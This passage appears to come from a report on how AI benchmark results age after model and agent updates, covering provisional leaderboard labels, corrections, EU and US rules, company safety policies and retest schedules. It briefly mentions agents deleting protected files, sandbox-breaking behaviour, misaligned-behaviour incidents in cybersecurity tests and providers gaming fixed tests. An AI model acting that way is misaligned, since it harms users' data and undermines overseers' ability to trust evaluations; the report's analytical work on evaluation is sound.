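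LMArena argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias vanishes rapidly as new votes come in. That is right if the score uses only the new votes, but if it also keeps the old ones, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones removes only half of the inflation.

A simple way to report an incomplete test is to publish the range of possible final scores. If an agent has attempted 90 of 100 tasks and passed 54, its score so far is 60%, but its final score could be anywhere from 54% to 64%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks tasks without an output as incorrect, which is equivalent to publishing the bottom of that range.

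A model due for replacement is a different case. Its score may need no revision, but it does need an expiry date. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena (formerly LMArena) records that on June 24, 2026 the site removed qwen3.7-plus-preview from its leaderboard for image questions and added qwen3.7-plus. The votes for the preview may have been sound, but they were for a different model than qwen3.7-plus.

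### The labels that public evaluators use

Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If voters judged the model before its public release, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires the label "preliminary" until the model has received enough fresh votes. Arena doesn't say how many votes that takes.

A provider can also get a score listed before the model's general release, under stricter conditions. It must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks, confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the provider breaks any of these promises, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again. These conditions address the Llama 4 problem only if providers keep their promises, and earlier sections showed how hard it is for outsiders to check that two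 models are the same.

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computer hardware runs AI models, has a firmer rule for ending provisional status. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind it, sorts results into three categories: systems customers can already buy or rent, systems about to go on sale ("Preview"), and research or internal systems. Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, a company with a Preview result must submit the finished product at the next round, or at the first round after 140 days if that is later. The Preview result becomes invalid if the product never appears or does not match it, allowing for noise.

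Unlike Arena's "enough fresh votes", this rule has a deadline and a default outcome. Its weakness is that the penalty comes months after the company has had the publicity. It would also need adapting for agents, since an agent's behaviour is much harder to reproduce than hardware speed.

Service failures can make a result provisional. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on an index of nine tests, retries a failed request up to 30 times, has staff review whatever still fails, and withholds results affected by persistent failures, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Tests that each model takes only once make up 45% of the index, although two of them have at least 1,000 questions, which reduces the noise.

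There is no shared convention for reporting provisional results, and the same word can have different meanings. "Preview" on ARC Prize's leaderboard marks an unofficial result that may be based on incomplete testing, while in MLPerf it marks a product that is not yet on sale. "Verified" at ARC Prize means that the foundation ran the test itself on hidden tasks, while at MLCommons it means that the result passed a review in which competing companies can inspect the code and file objections. Neither meaning of "verified" implies repeated runs, and ARC Prize's verified scores each come from a single run. There is also no common rule for how many runs or votes a provisional result should have before it becomes final.

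People also tend to drop labels when they copy scores. To prevent this, MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to put the word "unverified" beside every score that has not passed review. Anyone comparing two results must also point out differences in version, category and verification status. When MLCommons reports a violation, the company has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can enforce these rules because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Most publishers of agent benchmarks have not tried to use trademarks this way.

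### Corrections and version histories

Arena's changelog contains good and bad examples of corrections. On October 12, 2026, Arena explained why it was replacing Bash Recovery, a measure of how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command. The old measure ignored sessions without failures, so an agent that made no mistakes got no credit. Its simple rules for identifying failures also misclassified some commands, for example by counting a search with no results as an error. The new measure counts failures per command and uses a language model to identify them. Arena renamed it Bash Reliability, warned that many models' scores had shifted, and promised to publish recalculated past scores.

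The new name is useful because a reader who finds a Bash Recovery score in an old article will not mistake it for a Bash Reliability score.

An entry from July 12 is much less informative. Arena announced that claude-fable-5's scores on four leaderboards now used only votes from July 1 onwards. The entry doesn't give a reason or the old scores, so readers can't tell whether the model had changed, the earlier votes were faulty, or something else had happened.

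Android Bench, a test of how well models write Android apps, moves older models to an archive page. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) lists each archived batch by date, which is better than letting old results disappear. But it gives no reason why Claude Opus 4.6 is listed as archived on both June 9 and July 8. The benchmark also moved to a new testing framework on July 8, and the changelog doesn't include information on whether this affected scores.

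ARC Prize's policy covers two cases that most changelogs omit. If the foundation leaves out a model's result at one reasoning level, for example because requests kept timing out, it says so and explains why. If it removes a result because someone manipulated the test, it may publicly mark the result as invalid, and it promises to be open about the outcome. Without such notes, a missing score could mean that nobody ran the test, that the test failed, or that someone cheated.

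Publishers must also decide which errors to correct. MLPerf's reviewers may waive a fix for the current round if it would change performance by less than 2% and would not affect the ranking, provided the company makes the fix in the next round. This is reasonable when corrections take a lot of work. On a web page, where a correction takes a minute, correcting every known error and stating its size is safer.

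People who republish scores need version histories too. Sebastian Raschka, who copies Artificial Analysis's index into his gallery of models, stores the date he collected the data. His software checks the exact model name and the index version before it updates a score, and stops if it finds an error. Without these checks, readers could mistake a change in the index for a change in the model.

### A record for each result

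The table shows one invented result as it moves through three statuses. As in the previous section, we assume the agent's true spread between runs is 1.5 points.

| Field | September 3 | September 17 | November 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release checkpoint | Public snapshot 2026-09-03 | Public snapshot 2026-09-03 |
| Test dates | September 1 | September 10–16 | September 10–16 |
| Test and harness | Test 4.1, harness 2.3 | Test 4.1, harness 2.3 | Test 4.1, harness 2.3 |
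| Judge | Snapshot 2026-06-15 | Snapshot 2026-06-15 | Snapshot 2026-06-15 |
| Settings | High effort, 8-hour limit | High effort, 8-hour limit | High effort, 8-hour limit |
| Runs | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Score and 95% interval | 62.5% ± 2.1 | 61.0% ± 0.9 | 61.0% ± 0.9 |
| Earlier score | None | 62.5% (September 3) | 62.5% (September 3) |
| Status | Provisional | Confirmed | Superseded |
| Reason for status | Two runs, before release | Ten runs of the released model | Provider replaced the snapshot |
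| What ends the status | Ten runs of the public snapshot, due September 17 | A change to the model, test, harness or judge | Nothing; the new snapshot has its own entry |

The evaluator should decide before the second test what will count as confirmation. With two runs in the first test and ten in the second, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 2.3 points (1.96 × 1.5 × √(1/2 + 1/10)). The observed difference is 1.5 points, so the result is confirmed and the more precise score replaces the provisional one. If the score had dropped to 58%, the right response would have been to label the entry "corrected" and investigate whether the released model differed from the checkpoint.

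"Superseded" and "corrected" should mean different things. A superseded score is still right for the snapshot that was tested. In November, 61.0% is still the right score for the September snapshot, and a customer who pinned that snapshot can keep using the score. A corrected score was wrong or mislabeled. When Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, readers of OpenAI's launch post could not tell whether the figure had been superseded or corrected.

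If the ten runs have not finished by the due date of September 17, the entry should change to "unconfirmed" and drop out of any ranking, much as an unmatched Preview result becomes invalid in MLPerf. Otherwise a publisher could leave a flattering score provisional indefinitely.

Other proposals cover parts of this record. Fan and colleagues, who found large changes in safety scores between generations of small chat models, recommend that developers publish each score with the test date and either the exact checkpoint or its release date. They also want reports to state whether the test follows its standard protocol. These fields would stop a buyer from applying an old score to a new generation. They would help less in a case like Claude Code in spring 2026, when the model stayed the same but the product around it changed. Readers could have used a test date to match a score to Anthropic's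 account of the changes, but Anthropic did not publish that account until late April.

The record should also link to the agent's result on each task, so others can make the task-by-task comparisons described in the previous section.

Medicine has gone further in requiring such details. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise researchers to test a locked version of a model, repeat each case and keep the settings fixed. They note that many journals now require authors to follow a reporting checklist, and that TRIPOD-LLM provides one for studies of language models. Unlike an article, which has a final version, a leaderboard entry keeps changing, so besides the checklist items it needs to state its status, the reason for that status and the condition that would end it.

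A small team can manage all eleven fields because the testing software already has the data for most of them and can fill them in automatically. Only the last three require judgement.

### Publishing early or waiting

People choose between models in the days after a launch, and the provider's own scores will be available even if no one else has tested the model. Epoch AI often adds results to its database on the day of a release, while ARC Prize allows itself up to 30 days. MLPerf publishes only after a review, and one round in 2022 took 26 days from submission to publication. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after less than three months, so a 26-day delay would have lasted roughly a third of the older model's time as OpenAI's flagship.

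One reason to wait is that the first number published probably reaches more people than any later correction. A clear "provisional" label reduces this problem but does not remove it. For an ordinary capability score, it is usually better to publish early with a label and a due date, because a two-point error on launch day does little damage. But if two agents' intervals overlap heavily, an early publisher should give the scores without declaring a winner.

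Safety results need a different calculation. Suppose an evaluator finds early signs that an updated agent deletes protected files, and a proper test would take two weeks. Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *H* the harm that two weeks of silence would allow if it is, and *F* the cost of a false alarm. A warning now is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*H* + *F*)

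If silence about a real problem would do ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the evaluator should warn people once the probability of a problem exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, which is far below the confidence anyone would demand for a capability score. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the calculation shows that severe and fast-moving harms justify a warning on weak evidence.

Evaluators should hold reassuring safety results to a higher standard than alarming ones, even though companies have a strong incentive to publish the reassuring ones first. If an early test mistakenly suggests that an update has made an agent much safer, customers could remove other protections. Delaying the result by two weeks would do them little harm.

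An early warning still needs some checks, most of which take hours. The evaluator should read the logs to confirm that the agent did what the grader recorded, rule out the test environment as the cause, and record the exact snapshot and harness. If the finding would help attackers, the evaluator should tell the provider first and can leave the instructions for reproducing it out of the public version. This disclosure also needs a safeguard against endless delay, such as a publication date that the evaluator sets when it contacts the provider.

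The warning should also distinguish the observed failures from the estimated failure rate. Suppose the agent deleted protected files in two of 40 runs. Once someone has checked the logs, the two deletions are established, but the 5% rate is still provisional because its 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the next 400 runs are clean, the evaluator should lower the published rate to about 0.5%, keep the old figure visible, and leave the two deletions in the record.

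## What do laws and company safety policies require after an update?

No major AI law or company safety policy requires anyone to repeat an ordinary benchmark after an update. The rules deal with extreme harm, such as biological attacks, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. OpenAI's voluntary policy starts at harms of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The changes that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026 fell far below these thresholds.

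### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, with stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks. Article 53 requires companies to keep their technical documentation up to date, including evaluation results. Neither article specifies how large an update must be to require a new evaluation.

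The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a numerical threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a provider's duties for its modification if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so few companies will reach it.

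The guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's duties continue through every update and it can't use the one-third rule to avoid them.

Compute is easy to count but a poor measure of how much a safety score might change, because even fine-tuning that uses little compute can alter what a model refuses. Abraham and Bucknall add that the guidance mainly covers fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around a model.

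The more useful rules are in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code must assess the model's systemic risks and explain in a Model Report why they are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been "materially undermined". OpenAI's framework gives three examples: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. For deliberate changes, the Code requires the company to finish the new assessment before release.

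The Code also requires an update every six months for a company's most capable models. OpenAI lists three exceptions: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The six-month rule may matter less than it seems, because companies often replace their flagship models sooner.

The "similarly safe or safer" exception lets a company rely on an earlier model that has been through a full assessment. The company must not foresee the new model causing harm in any materially different way, or know of any difference that would increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin of error. A company that meets these conditions can also skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise expects.

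The Code does not set a numerical threshold for "negligible". Single runs are too noisy to show that a difference is negligible, so a company would need repeated runs and a non-inferiority test to use this exception properly.

### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law does not prescribe any particular test.

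The law doesn't define "substantially modified" either. It requires large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description, so each company writes its own definition. OpenAI's framework says the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. It gives no way to measure whether a change is material or substantial.

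Anthropic also keeps a separate legal compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework is weaker than the company's voluntary policy and sets no binding rules for models used only inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law, including the trigger for new and substantially modified models.

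The 2026 federal arrangements are voluntary. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for giving the government early access to leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether an update to an existing model would count as a new model.

### Company policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind once used growth in effective compute as a trigger for new evaluations. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently training uses it, so tripling both raises it ninefold. All three companies have since dropped this trigger.

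| Policy | What now leads to a new assessment | Measure of change | Dropped trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Three to six months have passed, or a new public model is "significantly more capable" | Time; capability, as the company judges it | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | A new or updated deployment has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | Capability, as the company judges it | Twofold growth in effective compute |
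| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Capability, as the company judges it | Sixfold growth in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning |

The old trigger in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) compared each model with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment, so small updates added up. Three updates that each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.6 would together raise it by a factor of 4.1 and require a new assessment, although none would come close alone. The six-month limit on fine-tuning also accumulated across updates. Anthropic measured it in calendar time because it had no way to estimate how much fine-tuning had improved a model.

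The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on regular Risk Reports, which cover all the company's public models and some internal ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these reports also assess the overall level of risk, unlike the system cards published with new models. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that it determines could pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research.

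Small changes also add up under the current comparison, because an update that receives no analysis does not become the new reference point. But "significantly" has no numerical definition, and Anthropic decides when a model meets that standard.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers an update if the model might reach a danger threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report does not address. It sets no fixed schedule. Its examples include every frontier model the company plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and significant changes in how customers can use an existing model. A new harness around an old model could therefore be covered. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

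OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It still used the framework's thresholds to classify its new Astra model on September 1.

### Three kinds of update

The table shows how the rules apply when the company that built the model releases a new flagship model, releases a modest fine-tune under the same name, or changes the system prompt or a safety classifier.

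| Rule | New flagship | Modest fine-tune | New prompt or classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Full assessment, unless similarly safe | If it materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | Same test as for a fine-tune |
| California and New York | Transparency report | If the company considers it substantial | Probably nothing |
| Anthropic | Separate analysis if significantly more capable | Usually the next Risk Report | Next Risk Report, if noteworthy |
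| OpenAI | Full set of automated evaluations | If capability rises unexpectedly and significantly | If the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment | If capability or performance rises materially | Same test as for a fine-tune |

The rules work best for a new flagship model. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reports that it ran more evaluations after an early assessment suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. With suitable tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. By the time it drew this conclusion, OpenAI had paused some training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold.

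Anthropic's policy does not tie Risk Reports to releases, but the company also tests its flagship models for their system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests that had made the company less certain. A risk assessment can therefore become outdated even if the model stays the same, which is a good argument for reassessing risk on a fixed schedule.

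Outside review takes longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Between July 15 and November 5, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and it released version 5.2 of both within days of the review.

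A modest fine-tune is harder to classify. OpenAI's framework covers an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but the company can't know whether an increase is unexpected until it tests the model. Under the framework, a fine-tuned version of a model below the "High" danger level ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The lighter evaluations in OpenAI's compliance document could test for such a gain, but the company says only that it may run them.

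Most of these triggers also depend on gains in capability, while a fine-tune may mainly change behaviour. A test of dangerous capabilities could easily miss a rise in harmful answers like the one between the two GPT-3.5 snapshots. The Code of Practice is better on this point because, under it, a change in the model's tendencies can also undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

Anthropic's next Risk Report could still cover the fine-tune, because it has to cover the models that are public on its coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Reports can be up to six months apart, so customers could use the updated model for months before the public sees a new assessment.

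Most of the rules are least likely to cover changes to prompts and classifiers. These changes use no training compute and don't alter the weights, so they would not obviously create a "modified version" of a model under California's law. Yet they can change what an agent will do for a customer. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. When Fable's classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so Fable's cybersecurity score depends partly on how often the classifier blocks requests.

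How often safeguards block requests can change sharply between versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which could be true if most of the requests they stopped blocking were harmless. Anthropic released this change under a new model name, with a new system card. If it had made the same change to Fable 5.1, neither California's law nor the Commission's compute guidance would clearly have required a new evaluation.

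Anthropic's policy would have covered it, but loosely. The company promises to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report or to "track and report noteworthy changes", generally in a later report, which may come months after the change. The policy also says the company should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but it does not specify a test for this.

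OpenAI's policy could require a new review before a change that made the existing safeguards report "no longer reasonably applicable". This would matter if the company weakened a safeguard that the report relied on. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. The company would therefore have a financial reason to scale back the monitoring later, and could do so without changing the model.

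### Fixed triggers or judgement

Abraham and Bucknall argue that words such as "material" and "substantial" are too vague. Unless the rules tie these words to measured behaviour, a company can decide that a change is too small to count, and outsiders have little basis for disagreeing. Existing duties also apply mainly to the model, while customers use a larger system that includes prompts, classifiers, routing and tools. Abraham and Bucknall propose separate triggers for changes in capability, behaviour and components.

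The criticism is strongest for California's law, which lets each large developer set its own test for a substantial modification. It is weaker for the Code of Practice, because a classifier change that undermined the company's safety case would count. Even there, the company is the first to judge whether that has happened.

The companies have good reasons to avoid fixed triggers. OpenAI's framework notes that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before, so a trigger based on compute could miss a large gain. Requiring a full evaluation after every prompt change would lead to many unnecessary evaluations, because most such changes don't affect catastrophic risk.

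Fixed deadlines can also lower the quality of testing. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and says the delay produced better work. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The company has an interest in a looser schedule, but a hurried test can underestimate a model's abilities and give false reassurance.

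However, leaving room for judgement makes decisions hard to check, even when a company publishes a lot of evidence. For example, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and AI's own contribution to research is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9²).

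In November 2026, Anthropic reached two different conclusions about this threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. A trigger based on expectations can give earlier warning than one based on test scores, but outsiders can't check it by rerunning tests.

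Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes such decisions as "vibes" because Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides without stating what result would have crossed the line. He thinks most of the decisions are good but objects to this one. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, though that estimate was for a newer internal model. The policy's threshold of 2 applies to the pace of progress rather than the productivity of researchers, so the two figures may not be comparable. If they are, the estimated range includes the threshold, and the evidence doesn't show whether it was crossed.

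Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of its automated-research threshold, it had to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its policy now requires an external reviewer to examine a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the current threshold and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Under the policy, another outside party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

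Companies have a stronger case for using their own judgement about how thoroughly to test an update than about whether to disclose it. A full evaluation can take weeks of expert work, so it makes sense to reserve it for changes that might matter. Disclosing that a classifier changed on a certain date takes little effort, and it lets others judge whether the company was right not to test again.

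## When should an agent be tested again?

An evaluator can retest an agent on a fixed schedule, such as every eight weeks, or after an event, such as a model update. A fixed schedule is easy to plan around and catches changes that nobody announced, but it wastes money when nothing has changed and can find changes late. If an agent is equally likely to change at any time, testing every eight weeks finds a change four weeks late on average. Testing after events is faster, but it only works for events the evaluator knows about.

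Zhang and Esposito's study of the job-interviewing agent shows that measured quality can jump without a logged change. The firm logged three changes to the live agent's behaviour between March and August 2026. The largest single jump in the quality index, 0.34 standard deviations, came in late May, more than five weeks after the first logged change and well before the second. The researchers could not tell whether someone had changed the agent outside its code repository, the vendor had updated the model under the same name, or the mix of interviews had shifted. An evaluator who tested only after logged changes would not have seen the jump until mid-July.

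The two approaches therefore work best together. The evaluator tests after every known major update and uses the calendar to catch everything else.

### Three triggers

Event-based testing requires someone to decide which events should lead to a new test. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty for the provider.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
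|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A large enough shift in the model's answers to a big, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, document search, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

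One way to measure drift is to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the lists from before and after the model update. Another is to count how often the model follows a required output format. The 2023 GPT-4 update that wrapped code in formatting marks could have set off this trigger, even though the code itself had improved. Updating the documentation would have been about the right response.

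The component trigger fills the largest gap in the existing rules, which mostly leave out changes to prompts and classifiers. In spring 2026 it would have required Anthropic to disclose Claude Code's lower reasoning effort and its instruction to write less. Only the drift trigger could have detected the memory bug, and only if the prompts had included resumed sessions.

Abraham and Bucknall say their numerical thresholds are only illustrative, and they leave open which behaviours matter most. They also warn that providers can game a fixed set of tests by tuning a model to do well on them while its behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time, so keeping a core set of tests fixed and rotating the rest seems a reasonable compromise.

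The capability trigger is also difficult to apply in practice, because nobody can know that an update has shifted a benchmark score without running at least part of the benchmark. Evaluators therefore have to run a small test first to find out whether they need a large one.

### How evidence ages

For calendar testing, the evaluator has to choose an interval. Zhang and Esposito treat this as a trade-off between the cost of testing and the cost of relying on an old score. Their model uses five quantities:

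- *c* is the cost of one test.
- *κ* (kappa) is the weekly cost of acting on an uncertain score, for each squared point of uncertainty.
- *q* is the rate at which the agent's true score drifts, measured as the variance that each week adds.
- *P*₀ is the variance of the evaluator's estimate just after a test.
- *D* is the size of change that the evaluator cares about.

The units are squared points because variances add up and standard deviations do not. After *s* weeks without a test, the variance of the estimate is *P*₀ + *qs*. Over an interval of *h* weeks it averages *P*₀ + *qh*/2, so the average weekly cost is:

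*c*/*h* + *κ*(*P*₀ + *qh*/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. If *P*₀ hardly depends on the interval, the total is lowest at:

*h*\* = √(2*c*/(*κq*))

The model also gives a horizon, the time after which the uncertainty is as large as the change the evaluator cares about:

*s* = (*D*² − *P*₀)/*q*

Suppose a test costs $500 and each squared point of variance in the score estimate costs $100 per week. The variance is 0.2 squared points just after a test and grows by 0.4 squared points per week. The evaluator cares about changes of two points.

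*h*\* = √(2 × 500/(100 × 0.4)) = √25 = 5 weeks

*s* = (2² − 0.2)/0.4 = 9.5 weeks

If the evaluator tests every five weeks, testing costs $100 a week and drift costs another $100. Testing twice as often or half as often would raise the total weekly cost from $200 to $250, so a rough estimate of the best interval is good enough. After 9.5 weeks without a test, the evaluator could no longer tell whether a two-point change had occurred.

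An evaluator can estimate *q* from past tests. Suppose each test consists of ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives each score a variance of 0.225. If the squared difference between scores from tests five weeks apart averages 2.45, noise in the two scores accounts for 0.45. Dividing the remaining 2.0 by five weeks gives an estimate for *q* of 0.4 squared points per week.

*κ* is harder to estimate. It depends on what people do with the score. If a new score would not change any decision, *κ* is zero, just as such a test has no value in Zhang and Esposito's model. The formula also treats a score that is too high as no worse than one that is too low, which is a poor assumption for safety. An evaluator could allow for this by choosing a high *κ* for safety tests. Quadrupling *κ* would halve the interval.

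Zhang and Esposito estimated that the interviewing agent's horizon was about five weeks. For *D* they used 0.20 standard deviations, the rise in the index around the April change, which was the largest of the three logged changes. They did not calculate the best interval for the agent because they did not know the cost of a test or of a wrong decision.

This estimate is very imprecise. It comes from one agent and 14 batches of interviews, and the 95% range for the drift rate gives horizons of 1 to 21 weeks. The model also assumes the score drifts gradually and in no particular direction, but the index moved in a few jumps. When the researchers excluded both the logged changes and the late-May jump, the remaining data were consistent with no drift. The five-week estimate therefore depends largely on one unexplained jump and isn't a reliable rule for other evaluators. Zhang and Esposito expect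 slower drift in agents that use dated snapshots and record every configuration change, and faster drift in agents that use an alias.

### How long an old model stays available

To measure an update's effect, an evaluator needs a score for the old version, and has limited time to get one before the provider retires that version. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. The notice providers give before retiring a model varies widely, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's retirement list and Google's *Gemini deprecations* show.

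| Provider | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 |
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5.1: October 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 |
| Google (Gemini API) | None stated | Gemini 4 Argon: December 1 to 15, 2026 |

OpenAI can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months, until January 14, 2027, and didn't say why. One of the snapshots it will retire that day is gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which gave Liu opposite results in May and June. Anyone who wants to use that snapshot to investigate why the results differed has until then, unless OpenAI sells them dedicated access.

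After the deadline, requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the evaluator notices immediately, but Google often sends requests for a retired model to a newer one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later announced that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, requests for gemini-4-argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15. An evaluator who keeps the old name in a test script will then record Carbon's score as Argon's. Google warns that Carbon can use more thinking tokens on complex tasks, so it may also exceed limits that the evaluator set for Argon.

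Evaluators who haven't used a model before have even less time on Google Cloud, which sells Gemini models through a separate service and stops accepting new users of a model a month before retiring it.

### A sequence around a major update

A reasonable plan has five steps. The table shows how much support each one has.

| Step | When | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the old agent's baseline | While the provider still serves the old snapshot | Strong: providers do withdraw models |
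| Run a small, fixed check | On the first day | Mostly judgement |
| Run the full test | Once serving settles | Limited: one new model in Epoch AI's comparison of hosts |
| Repeat the test on several days | Over the following week | Anthropic's advice, based on an effect it did not measure |
| Confirm or revise the result | When the planned runs are complete | Statistical theory; the threshold is a judgement |

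**Baseline.** The evaluator runs the old agent ten times on the current version of the test and saves all its output. These runs can also serve as the anchor run if the test changes later. If the provider replaces the model under the same name without notice, it's too late to run the baseline and the evaluator has to rely on the last calendar test, which is another reason to run calendar tests.

A **first-day check** is meant to find serious problems, such as a tool that no longer works, a setting that never reaches the model, or dangerous behaviour. It might use 50 of the full test's 500 tasks, with three runs of each, so it can't measure small changes. If the spread between runs is 1.5 points on 500 tasks, it is about 4.7 points on 50 typical ones. With ten baseline runs and three new ones, the check would reliably detect only changes of about nine points or more.

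A person should also read some of the agent's work. In a pre-release version of the interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito found that reviewers' overall impression had fallen from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while scores on the nine-part checklist barely changed. Someone using only the checklist would have missed the problem. Nearly all these ratings came from one reviewer, but the drop was large.

**Full test.** Hosts may serve a new model badly at first, as they did with GLM-4.6. The evaluator therefore needs to define when the service has settled, such as when fewer than 1% of attempts have technical errors on three successive days. If it hasn't settled by a deadline, perhaps two weeks, the test should go ahead anyway. Both the definition and the deadline are judgements. The early errors are worth reporting separately, because customers may be using the agent during this time.

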